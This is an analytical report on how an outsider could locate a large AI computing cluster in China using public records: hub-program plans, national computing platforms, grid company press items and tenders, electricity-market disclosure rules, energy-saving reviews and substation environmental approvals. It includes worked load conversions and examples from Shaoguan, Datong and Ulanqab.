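Officials cut some local plans before publishing them. The Yuzhong District Government's *渝中区算力经济发展三年行动计划（2025—2027年）* (2025), a computing plan for a district in central Chongqing, carries the note 此件删减后公开, "released after deletions". The deleted passages might contain sites and loads, or only budgets.

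Local news can supply what the city plan omits. The Liangjiang New Area Government's *Liangjiang to launch green data center* (2026) describes a China Telecom base due for completion by early June, with 2,000 to 3,000 cabinets of 8 kW each. Their total of 16 to 24 MW is a tenth or less of the IT power in the 300 MW cluster. A local government that publicizes a site this small would probably want to publicize a much larger one too, unless asked not to.

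Like the Chongqing plan, Inner Mongolia's policy for the Horinger zone lists no sites and gives no total load, but it is more useful because it offers large AI computing centers a quota of wind or solar capacity. Centers with over 10 billion yuan of fixed investment and more than 10,000 P of computing power can receive the quota once they are running. The 300 MW cluster would easily pass the computing threshold, so a list of recipients, if the region published one, would identify the sites an outsider most wants to find. The region also promises to reserve land for wind and solar plants and to plan the grid somewhat ahead of computing demand, so its officials must have load forecasts. As in Chongqing, details of single projects come out through other channels. For example, *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (China Daily, 2024) reports that a planning committee approved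 a 100 MW center in Horinger.

### What operators report to the state

Officials are building systems that would give them a much better view than any of these plans provides. Chongqing is connecting its scheduling platform to a national platform for monitoring and scheduling computing, with data flowing in both directions. The city wants to collect, record and report the data automatically. In the draft, it also promised to report the monitoring indicators to the national platform promptly and in full.

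The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a parallel scheme for connecting computing centers. A design document on the Shanghai government's website, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, describes one national node with regional and industry nodes below it. A supplier registers its computing resources and receives an identifier for them. The regional node then connects to the supplier's systems and exchanges data with the national node, so officials can see computing resources nationwide. Another component collects real-time operating information from suppliers, platforms and users.

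Operators of a regional node could therefore see individual suppliers in their region, and those at the national node could see across regions. Customers buy computing and submit tasks through a portal, which might show an outsider what is for sale but probably not how much power the site behind it draws. Officials may not learn the power draw from these systems either. In *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), the Shanghai Data Bureau and the city's communications regulator invited companies to join their platforms and required suppliers to report the type and scale of their computing, but did not mention power.

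Coverage is also incomplete. Shanghai's notice invites companies to sell through the platform but does not require them to. The ministry's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) applies to "public" computing resources, and aims to connect those of the leading companies by 2026 and most of the country's by 2028. A company that trains models on its own cluster and rents none of it out may have no public computing to connect.

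In a 2026 reply to a local political adviser, *区政务和数据局关于报送第20260064号提案答复意见的函*, the government of Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, reports that a district-owned company has installed 6,600 P of computing in Gui'an, Guizhou. This computing was not yet in the national network, which the district plans to join once its own platform is mature. Like Chongqing's base in Xinjiang, these machines could appear in the totals of two places or in neither, so adding up local figures is risky.

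*算力互联网体系架构研究报告(2025年)* (2026), from the government research institute CAICT, lists being unable to find computing resources as one of the practical problems of linking them across regions. Officials clearly know more than the program publishes, but they do not yet have a complete register of the country's computing.

The public gets summary figures. China had 1.59 million P of AI computing at the end of 2025, according to a National Data Administration report covered in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Hohhot has about 120,000 P, or between 7 and 8% of that total. At the conversion rates used for Chongqing, the 300 MW cluster would add between 7 and 16% to the country's AI computing, but only 1.1% to the electricity used by its computing centers. This is partly because the electricity total also covers ordinary servers, which add almost nothing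 to a count of AI computing.

The national computing total has changed too fast for one cluster to stand out, although it is in principle the more sensitive of the two national figures. An official plan translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, set a 2025 target of more than 300 EFLOPS (300,000 P), 35% of it for AI. That implies about 105,000 P of AI computing, and the reported figure is fifteen times as high. Much of the difference may be real growth, but some may come from counting at a lower numerical precision, which makes the same chips look faster. The total would also include the new cluster only if its owner reported it.

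### Projects that never open, and buildings that stand empty

Local governments have strong reasons to announce more computing than they will use. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in May 2026, describes them competing for data centers with subsidies, cheap rent, tax breaks and vouchers for computing. Shaanxi, which is not in any hub, built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks, hoping to become one. President Xi Jinping eventually rebuked local officials, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

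Sixth Tone reports that the program's size also attracted speculators, and that the NDRC estimated its total cost at up to 400 billion yuan. Yicai Global cites a state television estimate of more than 400 billion yuan a year for five years. When estimates for the whole program differ at least fivefold, an outsider has little reason to trust the budgets of individual projects.

The best national counts are from the end of 2024. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article by Irene and Nick, cites the state-run Science and Technology Daily's count of nearly 150 AI computing centers in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* cites a similar count of more than 500 announced and at least 150 completed. The two counts may well share a source. By the first count,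 27% of the roughly 550 projects were in operation, so an outsider who took them all for working sites would have been wrong about most of them.

Many of the rest will not open. Developers scrapped over 100 data center projects in the eighteen months to about mid-2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to TechRadar's *China could flood its market with affordable surplus computer power* and Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. These cancellations may include projects missing from the 2024 counts, so subtracting them from those counts would not reliably show how many projects remain.

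Most of the announced projects must also be far smaller than 300 MW. If 550 of them had averaged 100 MW, they would have needed 55 GW, nearly three times the average draw of all China's computing centers in 2025. An outsider looking for a very large cluster therefore has to rule out small projects as well as those that exist only as announcements, but the announcements often give only an investment sum. China Daily's *Horinger New Area promotes data center projects* (2022) cites local media reports that 14 data center projects worth 68.57 billion yuan would start in the Horinger zone that year. The average of 4.9 billion yuan per project is a poor guide to power because the budgets may or may not include the servers.

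Local targets can far exceed what has been budgeted. In March 2022, Qingyang planned to add 150,000 standard racks, or 375 MW of IT power, by the end of 2023, as the China Securities Journal reported in *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* (2022). The seven projects that had broken ground by June had a combined budget of 1.98 billion yuan. That is about 5,300 yuan per kilowatt of the target, far too little to build data centers on that scale. The projects were a better guide than the target to what was being built, because the newspaper named two of them, one for China Mobile and one for China Telecom, and reported how far construction had progressed.

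Company announcements need the same caution. Chindata (2025), a data center operator, announced projects in Shaoguan and Ulanqab with an industrial partner, HEC Group, and described their combined scale as "multi-gigawatt". Two gigawatts would equal nearly seven of the 300 MW clusters, but a partnership is not evidence of construction. Someone counting sites from headlines could also easily overcount by recording each phase of a project as a new site. CNISP Group, another operator, divides its data centers in Shanxi into three phases with fourteen buildings in total.

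Even a finished data center may use little of its computing capacity. The Science and Technology Daily described a center outside one western city where servers filled less than half the racks and ran at under 30% of their capacity, so less than 15% of the center's full capacity was in use. TechRadar puts typical utilization in 2025 at 20 to 30%, and The Strategist gives the same range for some western sites. According to MIT Technology Review, which TechRadar cites, local publications reported that as much as 80% of new capacity was idle.

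These figures may no longer describe the country as a whole. Tang Daosheng, a senior executive at Tencent, said in June 2026 that the company was short of computing power, according to the China Securities Journal's *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂* (2026). Tencent had missed its 2025 investment target mainly because it could not buy enough chips. A manager at the chip and server company Sugon claims that shared scheduling has raised its network's utilization from under 50% to full capacity, according to the Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with the shortage Tencent reports. Buildings can sit idle during a chip shortage, so an outsider who sees a new data center in 2026 should still ask whether it contains any chips.

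The NDRC's response may have made newer announcements more reliable. According to w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power*, the NDRC tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025 and barred local governments from small computing projects. Tom's Hardware reports that new projects must also have purchase contracts and meet minimum rates of use. A project that passed this check already has a customer, so its announcement deserves more weight than one from 2023.

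### Sites that need not appear

Counting announcements produces false alarms, and relying on program documents would miss real sites. Under the central government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), large data centers should "preferably" go in the data center cluster zones, and the hubs should take at least 60% of new computing capacity by the end of 2025. Up to 40% could therefore go elsewhere.

Irene and Nick list the ten provinces and cities with the most computing in CAICT's 2025 data. The list includes Shanxi and Shandong, which are outside the hubs, and omits Gansu and Ningxia, which are hubs. Ningxia's absence is surprising because a Carnegie Endowment (2026) map shows a large concentration of data centers there, though the map relies on public sources and may give more weight to places that announce a great deal. The accompanying commentary also cites reports of more data centers to come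 in Qinghai and Xinjiang, both outside the hubs.

Datong, in Shanxi, is outside the ten zones but has sites as large as the 300 MW cluster. In 2025 the city's environmental authority approved a substation for the second phase of the Volcano Cloud Taihang computing center, with three 150 MVA transformers, one of them a spare. The two in use could carry 270 MW at a power factor of 0.90. CNISP Group lists a design IT load of 600 MW for its Datong campus and 410 MW for its sites in Zhangjiakou, which is in a hub. The Datong campus may never reach its design load, but an outsider who searched only the ten zones would have missed the company's largest planned site.

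Places outside the program can look as if they belong to it. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, calls itself a core computing hub, but the title is provincial. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that the city subsidizes computing and electricity and has a fund of 2 billion yuan. A search for the Chinese word for "hub" would find Jiujiang alongside the eight national hubs, which helps an outsider looking for every candidate but would inflate a count of the program's sites.

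A ministry or the military has less reason than a company to appear in any of these documents. Developers mostly appear in them because they want something from the program, such as land, cheap power or customers. A government body that pays for its own site and uses all the computing itself may want none of these, and its machines would not ordinarily count as public computing. It is unclear whether such sites report to the national platform. A military cluster could be in the Horinger zone but missing from Hohhot's published total, so an outsider cannot treat that total as an upper limit on the city's computing.

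## What State Grid and China Southern Power Grid publish

A site that stays out of the hub program still needs electricity, usually from a grid company. The grid companies publish many investment plans, tenders, press items and engineering papers about their work. An outsider would want each document to give the name of a computing customer, a place, a size and a date.

### Investment plans and company reports

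Guo reports in *China's State Grid to Invest Record USD574 Billion Over Next Five Years* that State Grid plans to invest 4 trillion yuan in 2026–2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. Much of the money is for long-distance lines from deserts and hydropower bases, and the company wants to raise transmission capacity between regions by more than 30%. Zheng (2026) reports in *Grid upgrade to power tech prowess* that China Southern has a budget of 180 billion yuan for 2026. Zheng presents the spending partly as a response to AI data centers, but neither article mentions a computing customer, site or load.

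One cluster is too small to noticeably change these totals. The three substations that China Southern's Guangdong subsidiary built for computing in the city of Shaoguan cost a little over 650 million yuan, less than 0.4% of the parent company's 2026 budget.

Annual reports, social responsibility reports and bond prospectuses have the same weakness, because they describe a whole company and one cluster would not noticeably change its total sales. Prospectuses can be more specific about construction, since investors want to know what they are paying for. A large new substation might therefore appear in one, but the company has less reason to name the customers it would supply.

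State Grid's announcements about connection services can also produce false matches in a keyword search. *国家电网有限公司召开服务新能源高质量发展专题工作会* (2026) reports on a meeting the company held about these services on 28 February 2026, but the connections discussed were for wind and solar plants.

### Three substations and 22 projects in Shaoguan

Press items about a single city are much more useful. *算电协同护航广东“智能经济”提质奋进* (王, 许 and 刘, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Guangdong's grid company had built three main substations in Shaoguan to supply 22 computing projects. When complete, the projects will have 120,000 standard racks and 180,000 P of AI computing. The article reads like company publicity, but its figures are specific enough to check.

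At 2.5 kW per rack, 120,000 racks need 300 MW of IT power, or about 360 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. The computing target of 180,000 P would need between 180 and 380 MW at the rates used earlier, 1 to 2.1 kW per P. Both estimates suggest that the projects together need a few hundred megawatts.

They are also close to the size of the single cluster an outsider is looking for, so the total is easy to misread. Shared equally among 22 projects, it comes to less than 14 MW of IT power each. But the shares could be very unequal. The hub program steers data centers of 3,000 racks or more to Shaoguan. If 21 of the projects were exactly that size, the last one could have 57,000 racks, or about 140 MW, and the largest could be bigger if some of the others were smaller. The article gives no project names and does not match projects to substations, so an outsider cannot tell whether the power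 is spread evenly or concentrated in one project.

Other reports allow a better estimate of what is running. *2025年韶关“东数西算”集群 将实现“全绿电”* (孟, 2022) covered the grid company's early plans for the city. Two Xinhua articles from September 2026 give recent figures. *算力狂飙！“算电协同”这本账，韶关怎么算？* covers electricity and notes that an AI system helped write it. *算力赋能 文旅增色 韶关绘就粤北高质量发展新图景* quotes Xie Jinbao, a deputy director of the city's development and reform bureau.

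| Published figure for Shaoguan | Date of report | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Target of 500,000 racks by 2025 | May 2022 | 1,250 MW of IT power |
| 22 projects with 120,000 racks when complete | July 2026 | 300 MW of IT power |
| 170,000 racks built | September 2026 | 425 MW of IT power |
| 300,000 racks by the end of 2026 | September 2026 | 750 MW of IT power |
| 1.2 million racks by 2030 | September 2026 | 3,000 MW of IT power |
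| Over 45,000 P installed | September 2026 | 45 to 95 MW of IT power |
| 250 million kWh used in January–July 2026 | September 2026 | 49 MW of facility power on average |
| Peak load of about 100 MW | September 2026 | 100 MW of facility power |
| Peak load equal to 7.7% of transformer capacity | September 2026 | About 1,300 MVA |

Xie counts 170,000 racks already built, but the grid company's 22 projects will have only 120,000 when finished. He may be including projects the company leaves out, or counting racks differently.

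Judging by the electricity figures, most of the racks seem to be empty or idle. At a PUE of 1.2, a peak of 100 MW leaves roughly 83 MW for the computers, about a fifth of what 170,000 racks could carry. It is also within the range expected for 45,000 P of computing. So for a site in Shaoguan, the installed computing is a more reliable guide for an outsider than the number of racks.

Transformer capacity would be an even worse guide to the load. At a power factor of 0.90, 1,300 MVA could carry 1,170 MW, nearly twelve times the actual peak. Backup explains part of the gap. In 2022 a manager at the Shaoguan grid company told 孟 that it would provide full-capacity backup for the data centers. If half the transformers are spares, the rest can still carry about 585 MW. The company has built well ahead of demand, as it said it would, so a new substation in Shaoguan is weak evidence that a new cluster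 has started up.

If the whole zone peaked at 100 MW, no 300 MW cluster can have been running there at anything near full power. AI helped write the article that gives this peak figure, so it is worth checking against others. 聯合新聞網, the website of a Taiwanese newspaper, reports in *韶關演繹「一度電經濟學」* that six data centers in Shaoguan used over 170 million kWh in 2025, and that the zone used 26.34 million kWh in January 2026. According to 世界新聞網's *AI效應…粵用電破千億度 韶關國家級資料中心大增317.9%*, the zone's consumption in January–July 2026 was 317.9% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 60 million kWh in the first seven months of 2025. These figures fit plausibly with the 250 million kWh in the Xinhua article. However, they may all come from the same grid company, in which case they would all leave out any site that the company does not count as part of the zone.

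A new cluster would stand out in this series. From February to July the zone used about 37 million kWh a month, and the 300 MW cluster at 70% load would add 153 million, raising the monthly total fivefold. The cluster would also stand out in the city's count of installed AI computing capacity, which 吴 (2026), in *韶关上架智能算力达5.1万P，建成6个万卡集群*, puts at 51,000 P in late October. It would add at least 119,000 P at the conversion rates above. A new cluster would be much easier to detect in Shaoguan than in Ulanqab, where computing already uses more electricity in a month than Shaoguan's zone used in the first seven months of 2026.

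The outsider would then know that something large had arrived, but not which site it was. The Xinhua article on electricity lists China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Tencent, GDS and Chindata as companies that have moved in, but gives no load for any of them. *廣東第一季用電量增7.57%*, from 聯合新聞網, comes closer to describing a single site. In it, a member of the zone's working group describes a center with more than 4,000 high-power racks in four buildings, and says it uses as much electricity as a small county. He doesn't name the center, and "high-power" could cover a wide range of loads. At 8 kW per rack the center would have 32 MW of IT power, and at 20 kW it would have 80 MW.

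An outsider can't estimate a load from the money the grid company claims to save its customers. 王 and colleagues give 95 million yuan for 2025. Divided by the 170 million kWh that the six data centers used, that is 0.56 yuan per kWh, about four times the price advantage over the Pearl River Delta that the company advertises. Either the savings cover more customers than those six, or the company has calculated them generously.

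Substation plans could help an outsider judge whether Shaoguan's data center plans are realistic. Xie says the city has signed orders for 3.2 GW, 64 times as much as a year earlier. Supplying that load would take about 3,600 MVA of transformers even with no spares, nearly three times what the zone has. Public substations take so long to plan and build that those needed by 2030 should be in the planning papers by 2027 at the latest. If they are missing, many of the orders probably won't become working data centers by 2030, unless the customers plan to build their own substations or get their power elsewhere.

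### When a press item names the customer

Grid companies sometimes name the customer a substation is built for. In December 2024, Shanghai Electric Power announced the launch of its 220-kilovolt Lyuzhou substation in Qingpu district and said it was designed to supply Huawei's Lianqiu Lake research center, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *New substation to power Huawei's flagship R&D center in Shanghai* (2024). But Huawei's center was already well known, and the announcement came when the substation was ready, so it gave outsiders no early warning.

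The companies also publish figures for single customers in stories about saving energy. 张, 芦 and 陈, on the same newspaper page as the Shaoguan article, report that a shopping mall in Hangzhou uses about 5 million kWh in a summer month, 44% of it for air conditioning. That is an average of nearly 7 MW. A data center that took part in a similar program could appear in a similar story.

An article by 王宏霞 and 陈佳鑫 describes a test on 14 July 2026 in which State Grid's Qinghai subsidiary moved computing tasks from Wuxi, in eastern China, to Qinghai University's supercomputing center. The article gives the center's name, number of servers (964), usual load rate (65%) and adjustable load (roughly 1 MW), although the site is hundreds of times smaller than the 300 MW cluster. The subsidiary receives power data from five main data centers in the province, but the article doesn't name the other four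 or give their loads.

*China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han) reports an even smaller test. In December 2025, State Grid's Shanghai branch and China Telecom moved the work of 104 AI processors to Fujian province, which reduced the load in Shanghai by 50 kW. These pilots attract publicity because they are new, but the grid company has no such reason to publicize a large cluster that simply runs day and night.

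Zhao and colleagues also give totals for cities. Computing in Datong used more than 6 TWh in 2025, about 40% more than the year before, and makes up 26.2% of the local grid's load. As in Ulanqab, the increase of about 1.7 TWh could come from one 300 MW cluster or from many smaller additions. In Gui'an, in China Southern's territory, the local power authorities built a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's grid capacity. As in Shaoguan, an outsider can learn from this where demand is growing, but not whose demand it is.

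### Papers by grid engineers

The planners who know the most about future loads also publish research, but they tend to leave their own grid out of it. In *基于节点碳势的互联数据中心电-碳协同调度策略*, 郇, 刘 and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the Guangdong grid company's planning research center, describe a method for shifting computing between data centers to reduce carbon emissions. They test it on a modified IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model network used worldwide, so the results are easy to compare but the paper contains no real site.

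In *电力-算力协同*, 仝, 丁 and colleagues (2026) set out a six-layer architecture for coordinating power and computing and review existing practice, from single data centers to dispatch across regions. They work at the China Electric Power Research Institute, a Tsinghua University institute and State Grid's Beijing company. The paper is about the technology, so an outsider should not expect a list of loads. In *2026年及"十五五"全国电力供需形势分析展望*, 汲, 段 and colleagues (2026), at State Grid's energy research institute, assess supply and demand for the whole country, a scale too broad to show a single cluster.

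Engineers of this kind can reveal more in interviews than in their papers, as the State Grid engineer's remark about low loads in the north-west shows. An outsider could look for their conference talks and their comments in the trade press, where they may discuss real places.

### Tenders for substations and transformers

Grid companies buy their equipment through tenders, and a notice for a main transformer usually gives the substation's name, the voltage, the rating and a delivery date. An outsider can often work out the location from the substation's name, but the notice does not identify the customer.

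Published details may reveal little about a substation's eventual users, as with the 500-kilovolt Bushan substation in Guigang, Guangxi. China Southern began building it on 11 June 2026, according to a news item on the People's Daily's newspaper site. It will have one 750 MVA main transformer, two lines at 500 kilovolts and six at 220 kilovolts. At a power factor of 0.90, the transformer could carry 675 MW, enough for two 300 MW clusters. But the company gives ordinary reasons for the project: to strengthen the central part of Guangxi's grid and to meet fast-growing demand in Guigang. The substation's name doesn't identify a user either, since Bushan is an old place name in the area.

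A substation named after an industrial park would narrow the search a little more. If the park contains only data centers, the transformer rating would give an upper limit on their combined load, but that limit is of little use if the park also has a battery factory. An outsider would have to trace the lines leaving the substation, and the environmental reports for those lines are a better source than the tender.

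A cluster may also not show up in tenders at all. At the data center park in Datong, the data center company is building the 220-kilovolt substation itself for 150 million yuan, according to its environmental report. It will presumably buy the transformers too, so they may not appear in any State Grid tender. The grid company may still have to add equipment for one more line at the substation that feeds the park. If that job were named after the customer, the tender could be the best lead the grid company publishes, but an outsider would have to find it among thousands of others. Guo cites a Galaxy Securities estimate that State Grid's tenders for transformers and transmission equipment totaled 91.9 billion yuan in 2025.

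Tenders are therefore a poor way to find a cluster if the customer builds its own substation. They are more useful for monitoring an area that an outsider already suspects. Tenders for several large transformers in one county, with delivery dates close together, would justify a closer look at the county's project filings.

### What suppliers must disclose, and to whom

The material described so far is mostly what the companies choose to publish or need to publish to buy equipment. Two sets of NEA rules also require them to disclose certain information. The first, *供电企业信息公开实施办法* (2021), covers every company licensed to supply power. The second, *电力市场信息披露基本规则* (2024), covers the electricity markets, including the customers who buy there.

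| Information | Who must be able to see it |
|---|---|
| Spare capacity and bottlenecks in the local distribution grid, updated quarterly | General public |
| Plans for rationing power, and the order of cuts | General public |
| Name, industry and registration number of a customer in the market | General public |
| That customer's city, voltage, declared transformer capacity and peak demand | Market members |
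| Yearly total of new grid equipment at 220 kilovolts and above | Market members |
| The customer's hourly consumption and planned demand | Specific market members |
| Details and progress of a connection application | The applicant |

The duty to publish quarterly notices of spare capacity covers only the distribution grid, the lower-voltage network that serves most customers. If a district had 400 MVA free in March and 70 MVA in June, someone probably reserved or began using the difference, and a 300 MW cluster would be one candidate. But the substations for the two large Datong projects connect at 220 kilovolts, above the level that usually counts as distribution. A cluster could connect there without changing the notice, so a notice that shows no spare capacity does not rule one out. The notices are more relevant to sites of 10 or 20 MW.

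Suppliers have to publish their rationing plans so that customers know who will lose power first in a shortage. A plan that lists companies with the load each must shed would give an outsider both names and sizes. A data center might be missing from the list, though, if officials protect it from cuts.

An outsider cannot learn much more by asking, because only a supplier's customers may request information beyond what the supplier must publish, and they have to explain how it concerns them. Suppliers must also withhold state secrets and anything that might endanger national, public or economic security or social stability. They may not release a customer's commercial secrets unless the customer agrees or secrecy would seriously harm the public interest. The exception for consent may help explain why the press reports figures for the mall and the supercomputing center but not for other customers.

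The market rules come closest to giving an outsider what they need. They sort information into three classes. 公众信息 is for the general public. 公开信息, which a reader could easily translate as "public information", goes only to market members, such as generators, retailers and large customers. 特定信息 goes only to the particular members who need it, such as the company that sells a customer its power.

If the owner of the 300 MW cluster registers to buy power on a provincial market, anyone may see its name, its industry, the people legally responsible for it and its ties to other companies in the market. A new company registered as a data business would be worth investigating, especially if it shares an owner with a large technology firm. But only market members may see the city, voltage, transformer capacity and peak demand, so an outsider would have to find these elsewhere. A power retailer in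 the province could see in one entry that a particular company has 667 MVA of transformers in a particular city.

Even the customer's name may appear late, because the customer has to disclose its details once its registration takes effect and has little reason to register long before it needs power. The owner could also register a company with an uninformative name. If the entry does appear early, the name is mainly useful as a search term for finding the project filings and environmental reports.

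Market members also get more information about the grid than the public does, including plans for putting new equipment into service, a yearly diagram of the network at 500 kilovolts and above, and average flows on important lines and transformers. Before using the platform, they have to sign an undertaking that covers confidentiality, so an analyst who works for a market member can read this information but may not pass it on.

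Provinces apply the market rules differently. Gansu has drafted its own detailed provisions in *甘肃电力现货市场信息披露实施细则（征求意见稿）*. The national rules also let a region that cannot supply some required information report this to the NEA in writing. An outsider should check each provincial platform separately, because missing data in one province may reflect its local system rather than a lack of customers.

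Enforcement of the suppliers' disclosure duties is mild. Under the supervision measures, the regulator first orders a company to correct a failure to disclose, and fines it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan only if it refuses. *电力企业信息报送规定* (2024) also requires the companies to report regularly to the regulator, which should publish some of what it learns. The rules require suppliers to report on matters such as service, costs, prices and safety, but do not list individual customers.

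Suppliers' disclosure duties may soon change. The 2021 rules were valid for five years, and on 31 August 2026 the NEA invited comments on a revision, the news site TMTPost reported in *国家能源局综合司关于公开征求《供电企业信息公开实施办法》（修订稿）意见的通知* (2026). The most useful change for an outsider would be to extend the spare-capacity notices to 220 kilovolts.

### How the three companies differ

State Grid, China Southern and Inner Mongolia Power must follow the same disclosure rules, so they differ mainly in what they publicize. State Grid's subsidiaries publish detailed stories about single customers, usually ones with small loads. China Southern's Guangdong company has published more about a whole zone, Shaoguan, where an outsider can compare the substations with the reported load and the number of planned projects.

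The most informative figures for Inner Mongolia Power's area, such as Ulanqab's electricity total, come from other bodies. Zhao and colleagues report that Ulanqab has contracted for more than 5 million standard racks, which would be 12.5 GW of IT power, about fourteen times the average load implied by the city's statistics. A peak-load figure like Shaoguan's would show how much of this capacity is real, and Inner Mongolia Power is best placed to publish one.

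Inner Mongolia Power's ordinary publications would also be more useful because its territory, which includes Hohhot and Ulanqab, is smaller. A tender list or register of market customers for this area is short enough to read in full. An outsider with limited time would do better to follow the company's notices closely than to search State Grid's for the whole country.

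## What project approvals and company filings reveal

Grid companies rarely name the customer a substation serves, but a developer has to name itself in its filings with other authorities. It files the project with the local investment office, submits an energy report for review and gets an environmental report approved for its substation. If a listed company buys the site, a stock exchange may ask questions about it and publish the answers. An outsider who finds a company's name in one of these records can search for it in the others.

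### Project filings

The State Council's regulations on project filing, in force since 2017, set no minimum size, so the developer of a 300 MW cluster has to file unless secrecy rules exempt the project. Before construction starts, the developer uses a government website to enter its company details, the project's name, location, scale and contents, and the total investment. It also declares that the project complies with industrial policy. It doesn't have to enter the electrical load, and it can describe the scale in floor area, racks or petaflops.

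The local authority records a filing without judging whether the project makes sense, so a filing is weak evidence that anyone will build it. If nothing has happened after two years, the developer is supposed to explain why or withdraw the filing, but an outsider shouldn't rely on this rule to remove abandoned projects from the records.

A filing is mostly useful for its project name and code, and finding it depends on the search term because names vary. Of the 32 projects on the Beijing Development and Reform Commission's spot-check list, at least twelve appear from their names to be computing projects. Only two of those twelve names contain 数据中心, the ordinary Chinese term for a data center, while seven contain 算力 (computing power). Finding all twelve also requires searching for 智算 (AI computing) and 云计算 (cloud computing).

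Some computing centers belong to projects in other industries. One of the twelve is part of a life sciences base run by the display maker BOE, and another is attached to an environmental industry park in Shunyi district. An outsider who reads only the first few words of a project's name could miss both.

### Energy-saving reviews

The energy-saving review is the best published source for a site's size when the authority releases the figures. The NDRC's 2025 measures (Order No. 31) cover new construction, expansion, renovation and technical upgrades, according to UNEP's *Decree of the National Development and Reform Commission*, a summary in a United Nations database.

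Before the order, the NDRC's 2023 rules already barred developers from building without a passed review and from operating anything they had built without one. The main addition in 2025 is a carbon assessment. The Inner Mongolia government's rules require reviewers to carry it out at the same time as the review and include it in their opinion.

The Zhejiang government's draft has the most detailed thresholds. The table converts them into average loads, assuming the project uses only electricity.

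| Expected energy use per year | Average load | Who reviews it in Zhejiang |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 5,000 tons of coal equivalent | 0.9 to 4.6 MW | County |
| 5,000 to 10,000 tons | 4.6 to 9.3 MW | City |
| 10,000 to 50,000 tons | 9.3 to 46 MW | City, on behalf of the province |
| 50,000 tons or more | 46 MW or more | Province |
| 500,000 tons or more, in key sectors | About 180 MW or more | NDRC |

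The last row converts electricity to coal using the amount a power station would burn, which gives a higher figure than the heat content used in the other rows. By that conversion, the 300 MW cluster would need about 580,000 tons at 70% load, still above the NDRC's threshold. If the developer submitted it as two 150 MW projects, each would need about 290,000 tons and the province might review both. An outsider would therefore need to look for neighboring projects with similar names and add up their consumption.

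Reviewers usually express electricity use in 万千瓦时, or ten thousand kilowatt-hours. Suppose an opinion puts a data center's expected use at 184,000 万千瓦时 a year:

- 184,000 × 10,000 kWh = 1.84 billion kWh, or 1.84 TWh
- 1.84 billion kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 210,000 kW, or 210 MW

The site would draw an average of 210 MW. It needs 210 MW of capacity if it runs at full load all year, and 300 MW if it runs at 70%. At a PUE of 1.2, the IT equipment would use an average of 175 MW.

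If the opinion gives only tons of coal equivalent, the outsider has to check which conversion the reviewers used. The label 当量值 means the heat content of the electricity, and 等价值 means the coal burned at a power station to generate it. By heat content, the 1.84 TWh comes to about 226,000 tons. Reading that figure as coal burned at a power station would give an average load of 82 MW instead of 210 MW.

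The new carbon figure is a poorer guide to the site's electricity use. At roughly 0.53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, close to the national average, the site would account for almost a million tons a year. But data centers in the hubs are supposed to get 80% of their power from renewable sources. If reviewers count that power as carbon-free, the figure falls to a fifth, and an outsider who didn't know this would underestimate the site's electricity use fivefold.

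The developer supplies the consumption estimate, and developers tend to expect more use than they get, as the low loads in the north-west show. Understating consumption is riskier, because under the 2023 rules a project had to go back to the reviewers if its real consumption exceeded the approved level by 10% or more.

Reviewers publish these figures inconsistently. Beijing's list of checks names the project and company and gives the date and result, but leaves out energy use. The inspectors did all 32 checks online and found one violation, at a vaccine research center. An outsider can learn from the list that the twelve computing projects have reviews and that the inspectors found nothing wrong with them, but still has to find each review opinion to do the calculation.

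#### When the review has to come

The provinces define construction narrowly, so the ban on early construction still lets developers prepare a site. Under the Shaanxi Development and Reform Commission's rules of October 2025, construction begins when the developer breaks ground on the permanent works. Surveying, leveling the site, demolishing old buildings, and connecting water and power do not count. The Xinjiang draft lists similar exclusions. A satellite image could therefore show a cleared site with a temporary road and a power line months before the developer has to pass its review.

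Both provinces' rules also cover projects with no building work. A project that consists only of buying equipment counts as started when installation begins, and Shaanxi adds that the equipment must have arrived. This matters because many data centers stand partly empty. A company that filled an existing hall with AI servers might need a new review even though nothing changed on the outside, or it might rely on the review the building passed years earlier. An outsider who finds an old review would need to check whether it covers the current equipment.

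Some centers also operate without an energy-saving review. Yixin Technology, which runs AI computing centers, failed to obtain one for a center in the Nansha district of Guangzhou, according to a financial adviser's answers to the Shanghai Stock Exchange about a planned takeover of Yixin (Western Securities, 2026). Yixin sold the subsidiary that owned the center for 96.4 million yuan to a company controlled by Zhang Limin, who also controls Yixin and was to go on running the center.

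Anyone searching for Nansha's review opinion would have found nothing and could have concluded that the center didn't exist. A 300 MW cluster would be harder to build without a review, because it needs a large grid connection and the grid company asks for the project's approval documents. But the Nansha case shows that a missing review isn't proof that there is no site.

### Environmental reports for substations

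The environment ministry's 2021 catalog exempts power projects below 100 kilovolts from environmental assessment. Substations and lines at 110 or 220 kilovolts generally need the shorter of two kinds of report, and those at 500 kilovolts need the longer one. A large cluster can hardly stay below 100 kilovolts, because a 35-kilovolt line rarely carries more than about 20 MW and the 300 MW cluster would need at least fifteen of them.

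The authority usually posts the report for about five working days when accepting it and again before approving it. The approval tends to stay online longer. An outsider who checks once a month may therefore find the approval but miss the full report, with its maps and descriptions.

#### The Qidong substation

The Nantong Data Bureau's approval of 20 April 2026 shows what such a document contains. It is for a private 110-kilovolt substation in Qidong, a coastal city in Jiangsu province. The applicant is 启东中能易电云计算有限公司, whose name includes the words "cloud computing". The substation will be on the company's own premises in the economic development zone, south of Mudanjiang Road and east of Xiyuan Road. It will have two 40 MVA transformers, two incoming cables and 26 outgoing circuits at 10 kilovolts.

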